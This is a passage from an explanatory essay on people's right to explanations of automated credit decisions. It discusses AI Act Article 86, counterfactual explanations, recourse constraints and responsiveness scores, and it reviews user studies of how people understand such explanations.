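- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.
- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
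- No other EU law already gives them this right, and no valid exception applies.

The person can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This is less specific than the CJEU's ruling. In its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that the ruling should guide the interpretation of Article 86, since both concern a right to a meaningful explanation.

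It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, so on the wording of the law it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the rules that classify systems as high-risk among those postponed. A bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk systems until December 2027.

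The amended Act also exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private bank that keeps its present classifier might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Courts may read these provisions differently, but in December 2026 an applicant who wants an explanation would do better to rely on the GDPR.

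### The smallest change that would have led to approval

The court's suggestion describes a *counterfactual explanation*, which gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions in a 2018 article on the GDPR. A legal commentary on the ruling, CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, cites their article and favours the approach. A contrastive explanation in logic identifies only which features would have to change, whereas a counterfactual also gives their new values.

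Finding one is an optimisation problem. If x is the applicant's data and f is the classifier, the task is:

*find the x′ with the lowest distance(x, x′) such that f(x′) = "approve"*

Suppose another bank approves a loan if this condition holds, with savings and yearly income both in units of €10,000:

*2 × savings + income ≥ 10*

Dan, an invented applicant, has savings of 1 and an income of 5. His total is 7, so the bank refuses him. These changes would each bring him to exactly 10:

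| Change | Extra savings | Extra yearly income | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest straight line | €12,000 | €6,000 | 1.34 |
| Savings only | €15,000 | – | 1.50 |
| Income only | – | €30,000 | 3.00 |

The shortest line changes savings by twice as much as income because savings count double in the rule. If the bank prefers to change as few features as possible, it will tell Dan to save €15,000. Both pieces of advice are minimal by a reasonable definition.

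The straight-line answer also depends on the units. If the bank records savings in thousands of euros and leaves income as it is, the shortest line becomes €577 more in savings and €28,846 more in income, even though Dan and the rule haven't changed. Researchers usually divide each feature by how much it typically varies between people, which makes the answer independent of the units. But variation between people is a poor guide to what is hard for Dan. He may spend most of his salary on rent and be unable to save €15,000. Or he may be about to go from part-time to full-time work, in which case an extra €30,000 a year could be the easiest of the three.

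The bank could ask Dan. If effort grows in proportion to the amount, no mixture is easier than the better of the two single changes, so the bank only needs to ask whether saving another €10,000 is more than twice as hard for him as raising his yearly income by €10,000. If it is, raising his income is the easier route, and otherwise he should work on his savings. A mixture can be best only if each additional euro is harder than the last, which is what using the straight-line distance assumes. So choosing a distance means making an assumption about Dan's life that can't be checked mathematically.

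### What a person can actually change

A counterfactual can be correct but offer no *recourse*, which is a change that the affected person can make to obtain a better decision. CK's score apparently drew on facts such as her date of birth, address and sex. "You would have got the contract if you were ten years older" might be a faithful explanation, and it could help her challenge the decision, but she can't change her age.

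Ustun, Spangher and Liu showed in 2019 how to search for recourse with linear classifiers by adding limits on the possible changes to the optimisation problem. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, give examples of such limits for lending:

| Kind of limit | Example | Rule for the software |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nobody can change their age | The change is 0 |
| One direction | A record of a recent payment can appear but not disappear | The change is 0 or more |
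| Whole numbers | Late payments in the past year | The new value is a whole number from 0 to 12 |
| One category at a time | A person owns, rents or has other housing | Exactly one of the three is 1, the others are 0 |
| Logic | Without a savings account there are no savings in it | If the account is 0, the balance is 0 |
| Side effects | An account can't get older unless its owner does too | Age rises along with account history |

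People who know the subject can state these limits in ordinary language without understanding the classifier, and a programmer can turn each one into an equation or inequality. This is a modest way to add human knowledge to the mathematics, and it removes impossible advice, such as owning and renting the same home. However, limits that apply to everyone can't reflect Dan's rent, so he may still be unable to take an action that satisfies them all.

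### When there is no way to approval

Cheon and colleagues examine how lenders explain refusals. American law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the "principal reasons", and the consumer finance regulator recommends listing up to four. Many lenders pick the features with the largest SHAP or LIME scores. These methods measure what contributed to the prediction but don't account for what the applicant can change, so a lender can give applicants what Cheon and colleagues call reasons without recourse.

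They propose to rank features by a *responsiveness score*:

*score of a feature = share of the possible changes to that feature that lead to approval*

In their example, the classifier rejects a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor. Reducing the loans to two or to zero would lead to approval, but reducing them to one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so it scores 1. Age is fixed and scores 0. The calculation only needs the classifier's output for each possible change, so it works with any model.

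A lender can also use this method to detect people whom nothing would help. If every feature scores 0, either the person has to change several features at once or no possible change leads to approval. A further search can tell these cases apart. Cheon and colleagues checked three public lending datasets in this way, after sorting the features into bands so that the software could try every possibility. They found no recourse for these shares of refused applicants:

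| Dataset | Linear model | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home equity loans) | 22.2% | 31.3% | 53.1% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 28.6% | 11.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 0.2% | 11.5% |

A random forest, like boosted trees, combines many decision trees. The figures are based only on undisputed limits on what people can change, so the true number of people who have no way to get the decision changed may be higher. The figures also differ greatly between models trained on the same data, so a bank's choice of model affects how many people have a way to do so. The bank could compare models on this number as well as on accuracy before choosing one.

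The lists of reasons did badly. For the linear model on the HELOC data, 77% of the SHAP lists and 93% of the LIME lists contained no feature that would have led to approval if only that feature had changed. This was partly unavoidable, because only 41% of the refused applicants could have succeeded by changing one feature. Among those who could, SHAP listed at least one helpful feature for about 55% and LIME for about 18%. On the German credit data, SHAP listed no helpful feature for anyone, although 74% of the refused applicants could have succeeded by changing one feature. Leaving out features that no one can change, such as age, helped somewhat on all three datasets, but many lists still contained no helpful feature.

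Lists based on responsiveness scores contained only helpful features, which follows from how the scores are defined. The comparison shows that SHAP is the wrong tool for recourse, but Cheon and colleagues didn't test the lists on people, so it doesn't show that applicants would benefit from them.

One weakness of the score is that it counts every possible change equally. Cheon and colleagues mention a billion as a loose upper limit for income. With that limit, Dan's income would score above 0.999 because almost every income up to a billion euros would get him the loan, even though he would still need another €30,000 a year. Probabilistic explanations have the same problem. Sensible limits reduce the problem, and Cheon and colleagues suggest a version of the score that accounts for how hard each change is, but someone still has to find that out.

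A bank's explanation for a refusal can mislead an applicant who has no way to change the decision. Cheon and colleagues describe a model that predicts repayment from whether a person is 60 or older and whether they have savings of at least 60,000. In their invented data, most people aged 60 or older failed to repay, regardless of their savings, so the most accurate model predicts that none of them will repay. A 62-year-old who reads that savings were a reason for the refusal could spend years saving and still be refused.

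Cheon and colleagues would withhold the explanation in such cases and notify the developers or regulators. Notifying them is sensible, but withholding the explanation seems wrong. Under the GDPR, people can ask for an explanation whether or not they can improve their result, and this applicant has an unusually good reason to want one. "We refused you because of your age, and no amount of savings would have changed that" gives her nothing she can improve, but it does give her a strong basis for a complaint. BEUC similarly argues that explanations under Article 86 should enable people to recognise violations of their rights.

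This is also why a counterfactual alone may not satisfy the CJEU. It shows one way to a different result, but the court wants people to understand which of their data the company used and how. Dan could learn that €15,000 in savings would have been enough without finding out that the bank had his income wrong.

### What the experiments show

Researchers have published many methods for finding counterfactuals but have tested few of them on people. Keane, Kenny and colleagues surveyed 100 of these methods in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) and found user tests for 21%. In a later paper, the same group put the share at about 7%, perhaps because they counted more strictly.

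In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) tested whether the kind of feature used in an explanation matters, a factor the optimisation leaves out. Participants saw a simulated app's decisions about whether people were fit to drive after drinking. Some explanations referred to a category, such as whether the driver had a full stomach, and others to a quantity, such as the driver's weight. Participants then predicted the app's decisions on new cases.

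The 127 participants understood explanations about categories better than explanations about quantities. *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems* (2023), by the same three researchers, added an experiment with 211 people, who also did better when the app's explanations had turned quantities into categories. Both of Dan's features are quantities, so "savings of at least €25,000" might be easier for him to use than "an increase of €15,000", though the two mean the same in his case.

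Counterfactual explanations helped people predict an app's decisions better than no explanation did, but no better than causal explanations. Yet people found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more. A bank that judged its explanations by satisfaction surveys would overestimate how much its customers had learned from the counterfactuals.

The evidence on whether people want the smallest change is mixed. In *Counterfactual explanations for misclassified images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2023) asked people to alter misclassified images so that the classifier would get them right. People made larger changes than necessary, turning the image into a more typical example of the right class, whereas an algorithm may change a few pixels.

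In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) gave newcomers to an abstract game counterfactual feedback on their choices. One group saw the closest alternative that would have done better, and the other saw alternatives that also had to resemble typical data. The first group learned more, although the two groups rated the experience about equally. A small change probably makes it easier to see what made the difference. The two studies' results are compatible, since people may learn a rule best from small contrasts and still prefer to explain with clear examples. But neither study asked participants to change anything in their own lives.

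Two other papers come closer to that. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021), Singh, Miller and colleagues compared counterfactuals with explanations that name specific actions. With a counterfactual, Dan would learn that he needs €15,000 more in savings. With a directive explanation, he might be advised to save €500 a month for 30 months. People generally preferred directive explanations, but this depended on how feasible the action was and on their circumstances. In *GAM Coach* (2023), Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues let 41 people adjust a recourse plan, for example by ruling out features they didn't want to change. Participants preferred their personalised plans to generic ones.

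No published experiment seems to have followed rejected applicants to see whether they took the advice and got the loan. This would be the most direct test of recourse. A bank that already sends explanations could run it by randomly giving some applicants the usual list of reasons and others a counterfactual, then comparing how many in each group reapply successfully. The bank would have to follow them for a year or more and check that those who succeeded could afford their loans.

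### When the smallest change is bad advice

A minimal change puts the applicant only just past the approval threshold, so any error can lead to another refusal. Cheon and colleagues describe an applicant who was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve this person if they reduced the figure to between 65.1% and 67.7%, or to below 50.4%, but not in between. Advice based on the closest counterfactual would be to get just under 67.7%, but someone who went further and reached 55% would be refused again. "Below 50%" requires a bigger change, but it is safer and easier to understand. This fits the earlier finding that ranges improved people's understanding of counterfactuals while single values didn't.

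For another applicant, who earned 4,100 a month, the only change to income that led to approval was a cut of at least 581. This describes the model accurately, but no bank should send it as advice. It is useful to the bank because it shows that the model has learned something absurd. Checking for such cases before the model is used would help applicants more than a better-worded letter.

A counterfactual can also go out of date. Dan would need two and a half years to save €15,000 at €500 a month, and by then the bank may have retrained its classifier. The counterfactual was true of the model the bank used to refuse him, but he will probably read it as a promise. The bank could make it one by agreeing to honour the stated conditions for a fixed period. If it won't, it should say that the rules may change.

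Offering Dan a choice would avoid some of these difficulties. The bank could tell him he needs €15,000 more savings, or €30,000 more yearly income, or a combination in which each extra €1,000 of savings replaces €2,000 of income. The software can guarantee that every option leads to approval under the current rule. Dan knows about his rent and his prospects at work, so he is the right person to choose among the options.
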